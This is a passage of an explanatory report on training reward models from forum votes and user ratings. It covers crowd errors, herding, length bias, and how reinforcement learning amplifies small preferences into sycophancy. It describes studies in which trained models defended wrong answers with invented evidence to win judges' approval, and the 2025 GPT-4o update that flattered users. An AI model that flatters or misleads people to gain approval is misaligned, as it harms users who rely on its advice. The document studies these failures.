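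### What the timing rule removes and what it leaves

Let L be the later comment and E the earlier one, with approval rates a and numbers of viewers v. If L has the higher score, then

v(L) · a(L) > v(E) · a(E)

If a later comment overtakes an earlier one without being seen by more people, it must have the higher approval rate. Under that condition, the rule removes the advantage of being early.

That condition can fail because, according to Glenski and Weninger, Reddit's default order ranks comments by their ratio of upvotes to downvotes, so a late comment with a few quick upvotes can rise above older ones. If most of the thread's readers arrive after that, more of them will see the late comment. In the house-deposit thread, the rule discards the pair if A is older than B. If A is newer and early upvotes carried it to the top, the rule keeps the pair and labels A as the better answer, although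 readers who saw B were four times as likely to approve of it.

The rule also discards good evidence. Suppose the first person to reply is an expert whose answer gets the highest score in the thread. That answer is left out of the data. It can't be preferred in any pair, because no other comment is older, and it can't be rejected, because no other comment scored higher. The remaining pairs come from threads where a later comment outscored an earlier one, and these may differ from typical threads.

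Herding also remains a problem. Citing Muchnik and colleagues, the Stanford researchers warn that their labels may differ from what independent votes would give. They don't know whether visible scores change readers' preferences temporarily or permanently, and they caution that models trained on the data may not work well where people vote without seeing a score.

The researchers also note that most comments cite no sources, except in the strictly moderated history forum. A confident wrong answer or a joke passes every filter if it is posted late and wins the vote. Reddit's users are also disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries, so the voters don't represent the general public.

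Many labels rest on very few votes. A comment with a score of 3 counts as better than one with a score of 2, even though they differ by a single upvote. The researchers suggest that developers might use only pairs in which one score is at least twice the other, and limit the number of pairs from each post. Requiring that ratio should reduce random error, but it may do less about herding, because visible counts tend to widen the gap between winners and losers, as they did in the music market.

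### Other ways of making pairs

In 2021 work that predates the Stanford dataset, Anthropic used forum votes for preference model pre-training, which means training a reward model first on many cheap pairs and then on a smaller set of purpose-made comparisons. According to the Stanford page, Anthropic chose its Reddit pairs by a different method and did not release them. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes two of Anthropic's findings. Pre-training on forum pairs reduced the number of purpose-made comparisons needed later, and labels marking the better of two answers worked better than rankings of several answers.

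Wang and colleagues, some of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, then tried the idea on a much larger scale. They took 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and the question-and-answer site Quora, and compared models trained on each set. Stack Exchange gave the best results on standard tests, so they collected about 15 million pairs from it. To make a pair, they picked two answers to the same question at random and labeled the one with more net votes as preferred.

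The description of the method mentions no rule about posting times, so A beats B in the house-deposit thread whichever came first. The method also counts the asker's acceptance of an answer as one extra upvote. Since readers tend to vote for an answer once the asker has accepted it, one person's choice can affect the label twice. Most questions on Stack Exchange have only one answer, so the pairs come from the minority with at least two answers that have different scores.

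ComPRed is the dataset closest to this report's main cases. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) collected it from 187 Reddit forums for *COMPO*. Of its 1.37 million training pairs, 232,306 come from 11 forums about personal finance, investing and money. Another 706,981 come from forums about gender and sexuality, such as r/AskWomen, where people probably often ask about relationships.

ComPRed uses the Stanford timing rule and makes the optional filters compulsory. The preferred comment must have been posted later than the other and have at least twice as many upvotes, and no thread contributes more than five pairs. ComPRed also excludes pairs in which one comment has more than five times as many sentences as the other, which limits the advantage of length. But it excludes every comment that contains a web address. This probably removed many of the answers that linked to a source, so voters'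 reactions to evidence are partly missing from the data.

| Dataset | Where the pairs come from | Number of pairs | Score the winner needs | Must the winner be later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 18 Reddit forums | 385,563 | Higher | Yes |
| ComPRed | 187 Reddit forums | 1.37 million (training) | At least twice as high | Yes |
| WorldPM | Stack Exchange | About 15 million | Higher, with acceptance as an extra upvote | No rule described |

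(The Stanford group has also published a successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, which adds Stack Exchange and has between one and ten million rows.)

ComPRed stores the forum's name with each pair because the researchers wanted models to learn what each community prefers instead of an overall average. For that purpose, a label that records a trading forum's taste for gambling is accurate, even if the upvoted tip is bad advice for most people. The researchers warn that training a model on a community's preferences could reinforce its stereotypes and create echo chambers. They also treat each forum as if its members agreed, because Reddit doesn't reveal individual votes.

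### Votes on chatbots' answers

Arena, the site for comparing chatbots, gives both answers the same exposure and shows voters no earlier score to follow. This mostly avoids the two largest distortions in forum votes. But a single visitor decides each comparison, so one careless click can produce a wrong label, and the site has little control over how carefully people judge.

Surface features also seem to influence Arena votes a great deal. Wang and colleagues compared reward models' predictions with Arena votes and with the judgments of trained annotators, who had followed guidelines and had their work checked. Adjusting for length and formatting substantially changed how well the predictions matched Arena votes but hardly changed how well they matched the annotators' judgments. Careful instructions may therefore limit the influence of style more than hiding other people's votes does.

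With a chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the user rates one answer by itself, so the rating doesn't create a preference pair unless the chatbot has written another answer to the same question. Users can't see each other's ratings, which rules out herding. But most conversations may end without a rating, and the people who do rate could be unusually pleased or annoyed.

On Arena and in a chatbot, the voter is normally the person who asked the question and knows the circumstances better than bystanders on a forum do. But people often ask because they don't know the answer, and they usually vote before trying the advice, like the customers in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment who were satisfied with the bad adviser at first.

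## How much of the crowd's error does a reward model learn?

In the house-deposit example, 65 readers out of 100 prefer buying the shares (answer A) to using the savings account (answer B). Suppose a developer turns each reader's choice into its own preference pair and fits a reward model to all of them. Let d be A's lead, meaning A's reward minus B's. The average penalty is then

−0.65 · log σ(d) − 0.35 · log σ(−d)

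and it is smallest when σ(d) = 0.65, which gives

d = ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62

A model that fits the votes exactly therefore gives the wrong answer a lead of 0.62. Adding voters who split in the same proportion doesn't change that lead.

Forum data can turn a moderate shared error into a much bigger lead, because a forum pair usually records only which answer won, not how the votes split. Suppose many threads ask the same kind of question, and in each thread 101 independent voters prefer the risky answer with probability 0.65. The risky answer wins about 999 threads in every 1,000, and the lead that fits those labels is ln(999), or about 6.9. Here, more voters per thread would raise the lead further. Real leads should be smaller, because threads differ and developers stop training long before the model fits the labels exactly.

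Measuring how much of a lead is error requires knowing what the lead should have been. If readers who understood the risks would have split 20 to 80, A's lead should have been ln(20/80), or −1.39, so the shared mistake moved it by 2.0.

### Errors that survive averaging

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* works through a smaller shift of this kind. Its hypothesis is that stressful working conditions change what paid raters prefer, and that many raters change in the same direction. Let p₀ be the usual probability that a rater prefers A, f the share of judgments that raters make under strain, and δ the amount by which strain changes the probability. The overall probability of a vote for A is

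p = p₀ + f · δ

In one of the paper's examples, strain affects a fifth of the judgments and adds 0.15 to the probability, so p rises from 0.50 to 0.53. A's lead rises from zero to ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. If strain instead pushed some raters towards A and others equally towards B, δ would average zero and the lead would not change.

The formula doesn't include the number of raters or the correlation between them, so the expected shift is 0.03 in a workforce of any size. Checking whether raters agree won't reveal the shift, because they have all shifted in the same direction.

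A lead of 0.12 matters little in one pair, but if the same kind of answer gets it across thousands of pairs, the model can learn to reward the wording typical of such answers. The paper's figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured this effect of strain in preference data. But the same arithmetic applies to any shared habit, and optimism about shares, for example, could affect far more than a fifth of the votes on an investing forum.

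In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse another bias that labellers share, a preference for answers that agree with the user. They show that a single measure of this bias determines whether the learned reward favours agreement over correctness. They contrast this with rewards from a program that checks answers, such as a test of whether code runs. Those rewards favour wrong answers only when someone has specified the check badly, whereas a reward model can favour wrong answers even when it has learned exactly what its data contained.

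### One reward for a divided crowd

Voters often disagree, but a standard reward model gives each answer only one reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) uses a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues to work out which ranking the model learns. With unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of voters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

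Suppose a third answer to the house-deposit question, C, recommends keeping the money at home in cash. The 65 readers who like the shares rank the answers A, B, C, from best to worst. The other 35 think shares are the worst place for a deposit, so they rank the answers B, C, A. The table covers the case where all 100 readers compare every pair.

| Answer | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Total |
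|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: buy the shares | – | 65 | 65 | 130 |
| B: savings account | 35 | – | 100 | 135 |
| C: cash at home | 35 | 0 | – | 35 |

B has the highest total, although A beats it 65 to 35 when readers compare the two directly. The rewards that best fit all three comparisons put B ahead of A by about 0.08. B gains because every reader prefers it to C, while 35 readers prefer C to A.

This happens to produce the right answer. If the savings account and the shares swapped places in everyone's rankings, the same arithmetic would overturn a correct majority. Comparing more answers therefore changes how the model settles disagreements, but it doesn't reliably correct shared errors.

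Lin and Brown prove that a sufficiently dominant group gets its way on every pair. This is guaranteed if the group supplies a share of the data greater than

(T − 1) / (N + T)

where T is the number of answers. To find N, take each pair of answers that the groups disagree about, count how many other answers the dominant group ranks between them, and use the smallest count. In the example T is 3, and N is 0 because the larger group ranks nothing between A and B. The threshold is two thirds, which the 65 readers just miss. With 67 readers on their side, A would have come first. With only two answers the threshold is one half, the ordinary majority rule. It can be as high as 90 per cent with ten answers, although smaller majorities will often prevail too.

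The theorem concerns shares of the data, so a few people who vote constantly can count as the dominant group. Lin and Brown tested the idea on simulated moving robots, with one group of simulated users supplying ten times as much data as the others. The users had different goals, such as different target speeds, but all wanted the robot to avoid unsafe behaviour. The learned reward gave safe behaviour higher scores than unsafe behaviour, and it also gave excessively high scores to whatever the dominant group preferred.

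They also prove the first of these results, that if all users prefer one option to another, the learned reward for that option is higher too. This is good for safety rules, but the proof applies to any preference that everyone shares, including a mistaken one. If all 100 readers preferred the shares to the savings account, no third answer could give the savings account the higher reward.

### What forum votes taught the WorldPM models

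These results assume unlimited data and, in some cases, an exact fit. Real reward models learn from limited data and use the same parameters for every question, so they may miss some of the crowd's errors and add others. WorldPM, by Wang and colleagues, is the largest public experiment with forum votes. They compared Quora, Reddit and Stack Exchange by training a 7-billion-parameter language model on 800,000 pairs from each. They also trained a version on only Stack Exchange's mathematics forum.

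The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model picked the better answer. Guessing would score about 50. The objective tests pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, on subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. The Arena column shows how often each model agreed with visitors' votes. RM-Bench, like RewardBench, is a broader test of reward models.

| Source of the votes | Objective tests | Arena votes | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
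|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 57.7 | 60.2 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Reddit | 59.4 | 55.1 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.1 | 62.8 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.0 | 62.9 | 83.3 | 75.0 |

All the models did better than chance on the objective tests, but the one trained on Reddit chose the wrong answer two times in five. The model trained on Stack Exchange beat it by 2.7 points on these tests and by much more on the two broader ones.

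The texts differ as well as the votes, so this doesn't show that Reddit's voters make more mistakes. Stack Exchange has relatively few very short replies, for example, which the researchers attribute to strict moderation. The subject of the posts seems to matter less, since mathematics posts alone worked about as well as the whole site. To isolate the voters' errors, someone would have to train two models on the same answers and change only the labels.

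Wang and colleagues came closer to this when they used an existing reward model to filter out every pair on which it disagreed with the votes. The score on the objective tests rose from 57.7 to 62.9 per cent for Quora and from 62.1 to 64.1 per cent for Stack Exchange. They also trained models only on the pairs where the filter and the votes disagreed. Those models picked the correct answer 35 or 36 per cent of the time, well below chance.

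The same result would appear if voters had chosen at random, so it doesn't prove that the votes in those pairs were systematically wrong. The filter was 72.8 per cent accurate on the objective tests, so the votes that contradicted it would be mostly bad labels, whatever had caused them. The researchers instead think the rejected votes express real preferences, and warn that filtering teaches the new model to copy the old one's judgment.

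The size of the winning margin made little difference. The resulting model got 59.4 per cent on the objective tests when the two scores differed by only one or two votes, and 60.5 per cent when they differed by 11 or more. Reward models tolerate a good deal of random error, so noisier labels at the narrow margins may have done little harm. The result also gives developers little reason to think that a wide margin makes a label much more reliable.

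### More votes and larger models

The researchers then trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. They used three kinds of test.

| Type of test | What the model has to do | Effect of more training |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject answers with planted errors, or polished answers that miss the question | Steady improvement at every size |
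| Objective | Pick the correct answer | No general improvement at 1.5 billion parameters, mixed at 7 billion, improvement on all six tests at 72 billion |
| Subjective | Match the choices of Arena visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4 | Soon stopped improving, and sometimes got worse |

The objective results suggest that Stack Exchange's voters did not mostly prefer wrong answers, since training on millions of such votes should have made the largest model worse at finding right ones. A large model has also learned more mathematics and programming before it is trained on any votes. It may mainly learn from the votes that correct answers tend to win, and then use its earlier training to recognise them.

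This would explain how a model trained on votes can sometimes correct a voter. In one Arena comparison, the question was whether a + c must divide b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. The visitor chose an answer with a false proof that it must. The other answer gave a counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The WorldPM model gave the false proof a reward of −1.84 and the counterexample a reward of 0.76. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these rewards imply a 93 per cent chance that a person would prefer the correct answer. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the point, so it doesn't show how often such corrections happen.

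Training on votes first also helped models learn from better data later. Wang and colleagues trained 72-billion-parameter models on about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators. On one mathematics test, the model with no earlier training on votes picked the correct answer in 69.9 per cent of pairs, while the model that started from WorldPM did so in 77.2 per cent, after an adjustment for style. The gains were usually smaller with larger sets of comparisons, and a few scores fell.

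None of these tests covers advice about investments or relationships. The improvement with scale may not carry over to such advice, which voters can rarely check.

### Leaning on length more than the voters did

A reward model can also add errors of its own. Longer answers on Stack Exchange tend to get more votes, perhaps because their writers put in more effort. The WorldPM models learned this pattern early in training, when their accuracy was 82 per cent on pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer but only 57 per cent where they had preferred the shorter one.

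Suppose voters prefer the longer answer in 60 out of 100 pairs, and a reward model has learned only to score length. The model scores the longer answer higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, which describes the votes accurately. But this gives the longer answer the higher reward in all 100 pairs, even though voters preferred it in only 60.

As the model learns more about content, content can outweigh length in more of its choices. With the accuracies above, it would choose the longer answer in about 49 of the 60 pairs where voters did and 17 of the 40 where they didn't. The total, 66 out of 100, is closer to the voters' 60 but still too high. The 60 is invented, but Wang and colleagues also found that the models' choices in their data followed length more closely than the votes did. They suggest that models with too little training or capacity rely on features that are easy to detect.

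With more training, accuracy rose gradually on pairs where the shorter response won and stayed about the same on other pairs. Larger models depended less on length and on formatting such as lists and headings, but their choices still followed these features more closely than the voters' choices did.

Scale could help here because shorter answers had won many of the votes, and to predict those votes, a model had to learn what made the shorter answers better. If nearly all voters favor a confident tone whether or not the content is right, the data has few examples of a less confident answer winning, and a model predicts the votes better by learning to reward the tone. More votes can therefore reduce a model's exaggeration of what voters like, but they can't be expected to remove a mistake that voters consistently make.

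A reward model for Meta's chatbot seems to have learned tone and little about accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers trained it to predict whether users would give a message a "love" reaction, using a million conversations, a tenth of which included that reaction. Users often loved encouraging messages and pleasant endings, but also factual answers they thought were correct. The reward model gave high scores to warm, empathetic messages, many of them farewells, and was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. The researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

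### From a slight preference in the data to a strong one in the model

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of several such biases in the training data. They studied four reward models and five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model write two answers to each, as similar as possible except that one had much more of the feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the reward models'.

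The models' choices differed from the majority's in 39.4 per cent of cases on average, and in more than half of the cases for jargon and for vagueness. Across the five features, people were on average slightly less likely to choose an option with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model was clearly more likely to choose it (+0.36).

The researchers then examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train all four models. When only one of the two answers used a list, people had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time; when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. A model can learn a stronger preference from such imbalances, much as it can learn to consistently favour longer answers when the data favours them only slightly.

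A model's strong preference doesn't always depart from what people want. The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5 per cent of pairs, but people liked the lists too, and models and people disagreed less about lists than about any other feature. With jargon, people's tastes seemed to change between the training data and the experiment. Jargon may have been more obvious in the rewritten answers, and in ordinary answers it may come with real expertise. The correlations don't prove that the imbalances in the data caused the models' preferences. The training data also combined several datasets, including comparisons by trained annotators, so these results are about human feedback in general, not forum votes specifically.

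To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues made new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as heavy jargon, and had a language model rewrite the losing answer to add it. They kept the original winner as the preferred answer. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary examples from Arena.

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. For length it fell by only 3.4.

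The models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for agreement with the user. The models had already favoured lists about as much as people did, and agreement less than people did, so pushing them further from these features took them further from human judgment. The method is limited as a cure for crowd errors because it measures success by what a majority of people prefer. If people are wrong to like being agreed with, a model that favours agreement less than they do may be better, even though it scores worse. The experiments also used only single questions in English, and artificial rewrites may not resemble how these features occur in ordinary answers.

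Other biases may not come from the preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some to the language model that developers start from. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with opinion surveys and found that the models tended to match the views of the same social groups better than those of others. Some also gave higher rewards to answers that repeated stereotypes. The study didn't establish where these tendencies came from. A developer who finds a bias in a reward model therefore can't assume that voters put it there. A good score on a standard test doesn't rule out bias either, as the title of *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) indicates.

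### The missing test on advice

No one appears to have published a reward model trained on votes about investing or relationships and tested against what happened to people who followed the advice. It is therefore unknown how much of the crowd's error such a model would learn.

The closest work on votes measures approval. In their work on ComPRed, which includes finance forums, Kumar and colleagues trained reward models to predict which comment a forum's members would prefer. The predictions were more accurate when the model's input included the forum a question came from. If a forum's members shared a mistake, more accurate predictions would mean that the model had learned the mistake better.

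*TuringAdvice* (2020) used Reddit questions about relationships and other everyday problems. It treated the top-scoring advice as the most helpful and asked paid crowd workers to compare it with advice from language models. The workers' grades are a second opinion on the advice, but they don't show whether it helped people who followed it. *LLUMI* (2026) trained a language model to write supportive replies to people with mental health problems. It trained the model directly on 4,390 preference pairs based largely on Reddit scores, so there was no separate reward model to test.

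Research on finance uses outcomes but not crowd votes. *Trading-R1* (2025) trained a model to recommend trades, using labels calculated from share returns. *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026) used a reward designed by its developers, then evaluated the advice by a judge's scores and by its estimated effect on profit. The two methods ranked the models differently, so advice that a judge prefers won't necessarily earn more.

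Share tips would allow a direct test. Researchers could collect pairs of tips that appeared on a forum at the same time and train two reward models on them. One would be trained to predict which tip got more votes in its first day, and the other to predict which had the higher abnormal return over the following year. Both would then score later tips. If the tips that the first model scored highly did worse than the rest, that model would have learned the crowd's error. The second model would show whether the texts contained any useful information about returns.

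## What happens when a language model is trained to win approval?

A reward model that fits the house-deposit votes exactly scores buying the shares (answer A) 0.62 higher than the savings account (answer B), which corresponds to 35 out of 100 readers preferring B. A language model trained on those rewards may still recommend the shares almost every time, because reinforcement learning pushes it towards whatever scores highest rather than towards matching the readers' split.

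### From a small lead to near-certainty

The training algorithm tries to maximise the average reward minus a penalty, which is τ times the distance from the starting model π₀. Shapira and colleagues analyse the best possible result:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

π*(y | x) is the probability that the best model gives answer y to question x. It equals the starting model's probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1.

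With only two answers, the exponential is easy to derive. Let p be the starting model's probability of choosing A, q the trained model's probability, and d A's lead in reward. The algorithm has to find the q that maximises

q · d − τ · [q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The first term rises with q, and the penalty grows as q moves away from p. They balance when

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + d/τ

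so training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(d/τ). When d is ln(65/35), that factor is (65/35)^(1/τ). A penalty weight of 0.1 raises 65/35 to the tenth power, which is about 488. If the model was equally likely to recommend either answer at first, it now recommends the shares 488 times for every time it recommends the savings account.

The table's last column repeats the calculation for a 53-to-47 split, the same size of error as in the earlier example of raters under strain. The model starts from even odds in every row.

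| Penalty weight τ | Odds of A against B (65–35 vote) | How often the model recommends A (65–35 vote) | How often the model recommends A (53–47 vote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 65% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 to 1 | 78% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 22 to 1 | 96% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 488 to 1 | 99.8% | 77% |

At a weight of 1, the model recommends the shares exactly as often as readers preferred them, and at lower weights it exaggerates their preference. It would exaggerate a correct preference just as much. If readers had understood the risks and 80% had preferred the savings account, a model trained with a weight of 0.1 would favour that account by about a million to one. When the penalty is weak, the model's recommendations therefore depend much more on which answer most readers prefer than on the size of the majority.

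The result also depends on the starting model. A model that favoured the savings account by 100 to 1 would end up favouring the shares by almost 5 to 1. A model that never recommended the shares would never start to, because the formula multiplies the starting probability, which is zero.

### Why real training falls short of the formula

The formula assumes that training can set the probability of every answer to every question separately, and that training continues until no improvement is possible. Real language models use the same parameters for all questions, so a change that increases reward on one question can reduce it on another. Developers also stop training early, and the algorithm can't reward an answer the model never writes during training.

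A penalty weight of 0.1 has no fixed meaning either, because the result depends only on the ratio d/τ. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the weight. The figure of 488 to 1 therefore illustrates the mechanism and doesn't predict what a particular chatbot would do.

With more than two possible answers, average rewards can be misleading. Shapira and colleagues point out that under strong optimisation, a few answers with very high rewards can decide the outcome. Suppose every answer recommending the savings account has a reward of 0. Of the answers recommending the shares, 99 in 100 have a reward of −0.1, and one in 100, which is unusually charming, has a reward of 1. On average, the shares score lower. If the model starts out equally likely to recommend either, a penalty weight of 1 makes it slightly less likely to recommend the shares. With a weight of 0.1, the odds of a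 charming answer relative to a savings answer rise about 22,000-fold, and the model recommends the shares about 220 times as often as the savings account.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether rewards predict the direction of change. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the mistake, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the corrections on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

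The researchers then applied a simpler optimisation method, best-of-N, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N reduced agreement with the user's mistake on most questions, where the rewards favoured correction, but increased it on a large minority, where they favoured agreement. Across all questions, though, a model trained with reinforcement learning agreed with mistakes more often than the corresponding model without that training.

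Best-of-N can be even less sensitive to the size of a lead. If a model is equally likely to recommend the shares or the savings account and writes ten answers, at least one will recommend the shares 99.9 per cent of the time. If the reward model always scores such answers even slightly higher, the user will see a recommendation for the shares just as often.

### More convincing without being more correct

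In an influential early experiment, a model seemed to learn to persuade people of wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. One of their reward models had learned from Arena votes. People then had three minutes per question to judge whether the language model was right.

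Training the language model with the Arena-based reward model raised the judges' approval rate by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed the accuracy of the answers. On questions that the language model got wrong both before and after training, judges accepted the wrong answer 46.7 per cent of the time before training and 70.2 per cent afterwards. The trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In a similar experiment on programming, judges also became worse at spotting faulty programs after the model was trained, although the reward came from two easy tests of the code rather than a model of people's preferences.

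Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that it had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model hadn't seen the stories at all, so it could judge only how plausible an argument sounded.

They repeated the training with a newer language model that could reason before answering, and gave the full story to both this model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, where guessing would score 50. They reran only the version with the general reward model, which was trained on people's preferences, and didn't repeat the human judging, so they haven't shown that the original judges' mistakes would disappear. But the rerun is good evidence that training on people's preferences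 can make a language model more accurate when the reward model can check its answers.

The faulty version may be closer to relationship advice, where neither the voters nor the chatbot can check the asker's account of events, so approval depends heavily on how convincing the advice sounds.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

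OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The company believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards them.

A small change in the balance between signals could have a large effect. Suppose the main signal puts the savings account 0.3 ahead of the shares, while users' ratings put the shares 0.62 ahead. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total reward and the ratings for 20, the savings account leads by about 0.12. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and even starting odds, the model recommends the shares 24 per cent of the time. If the balance changes to 60 and 40, the shares lead by about 0.07, and the model recommends them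 66 per cent of the time. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.)

OpenAI also relied on users' approval when it tested the update, which was unlikely to expose a fault that users' approval had helped to create. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

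OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and the company suspects that several changes that had each looked beneficial caused the problem together. The episode is therefore good evidence that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used product, but it doesn't show how much they contributed. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

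### Why people give flattering advice good ratings

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied chatbots' advice on personal conflicts. They used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. In every post, readers had decided against the poster. Answers from eleven chatbot models supported the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average.

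This comparison treats a crowd's verdict as the correct answer, but the crowd could be wrong. The researchers warn that the verdict may reflect the norms of a particular population, although they got similar results with judgments from paid online workers. One reason to trust these verdicts more than most is that readers condemned the poster despite hearing only the poster's side of the story, which should make them lenient.

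The researchers then tested how such advice affects people. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes where Reddit users had sided against the poster, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In a third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to either endorse or criticise their actions. The percentages in the table compare average ratings on seven-point scales.

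| Effect of the endorsing reply, compared with the critical one | Imagined disputes | Participants' own conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the reply's quality | 9% to 15% higher | 9% higher |

People who discussed their own conflict with the endorsing chatbot also trusted it more and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again for similar questions. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who received endorsement.

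A developer who collected these ratings would record the endorsing reply as the better one. The average difference in rated quality was about half a point to one point on the seven-point scale, but training can turn a small preference into a strong one. The harm is less certain for the participants' own conflicts, because no independent person judged who was at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The surveys measured people's intentions straight after the advice, not what they later did. There was also no neutral reply, so criticism may account for part of the difference.

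The effect of training a model to win approval depends on whose approval it is. A chatbot's user is usually a party to the dispute and may enjoy hearing that they were right. Forum voters are bystanders, and in these 2,000 cases they preferred to criticize the poster. Training on their votes might therefore make a model less flattering but also teach it any mistakes the voters share.

### Break-ups and risky investments

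Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, asked five chatbot models 100 questions about major decisions, including 20 about break-ups and 20 about investments. In one question, much like the house-deposit case, someone had received a large inheritance and wanted to put nearly all of it into a single investment. In another, someone whose partner belittled and tried to control them asked whether to break up.

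In one experiment, researchers asked the models to choose an answer on a scale from "yes" to "no", then pressed them to reconsider. When the user announced a decision and asked for agreement, most models moved towards that decision, whether it was "yes" or "no". After "I don't want to do it. Agree with me", GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek moved towards "no" more than 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini rarely changed its answer.

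In a second experiment, the models answered freely and GPT-4o graded the answers for safety. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored lowest, with 81 per cent on break-ups and 75 per cent on investments, while o4-mini scored 100 per cent on both. The grading treated telling people what to do as unsafe, so an answer that asks the heir several thoughtful questions would score higher than one that tells the heir not to go ahead. Claude often lost points for supporting a break-up in a clearly abusive relationship or opposing a clearly unsound investment, which many people would call good advice.

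In the study, the user's stated wish could change the recommendation even though the facts hadn't changed. Someone who has already decided to buy the shares could easily get a chatbot to agree and mistake that for an independent opinion. The study doesn't show how the models came to behave this way or how the advice would have turned out.

### Chatbots do not simply copy a crowd

Deployed chatbots don't reproduce forum opinion. They recommend leaving a partner less often than Reddit's top comments do, and they side with posters whom Reddit users condemn. Developers also train them on much more than votes. Research from 2026 suggests votes are only one source of sycophancy, and perhaps not the main one.

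Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether preference data favours agreement with the user by having a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user's claims. In Arena votes, the winning answer agreed with the user more than the losing answer did in 28.4 per cent of pairs and less in 19.8 per cent. The two were graded equal in the rest. This is a modest preference for agreement, and part of it is appropriate because some of the claims were true.

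When the user had made an invalid claim about morals or personal relationships, however, the gap between those two figures grew from 8.6 to 23.4 percentage points. In another dataset, collected from people in five countries to study diverse values, the gap for the same kind of claim was −2.3 points, so voters slightly preferred less agreement. People's preference for agreement therefore isn't fixed, and may depend on who is voting and what the researchers ask them to do.

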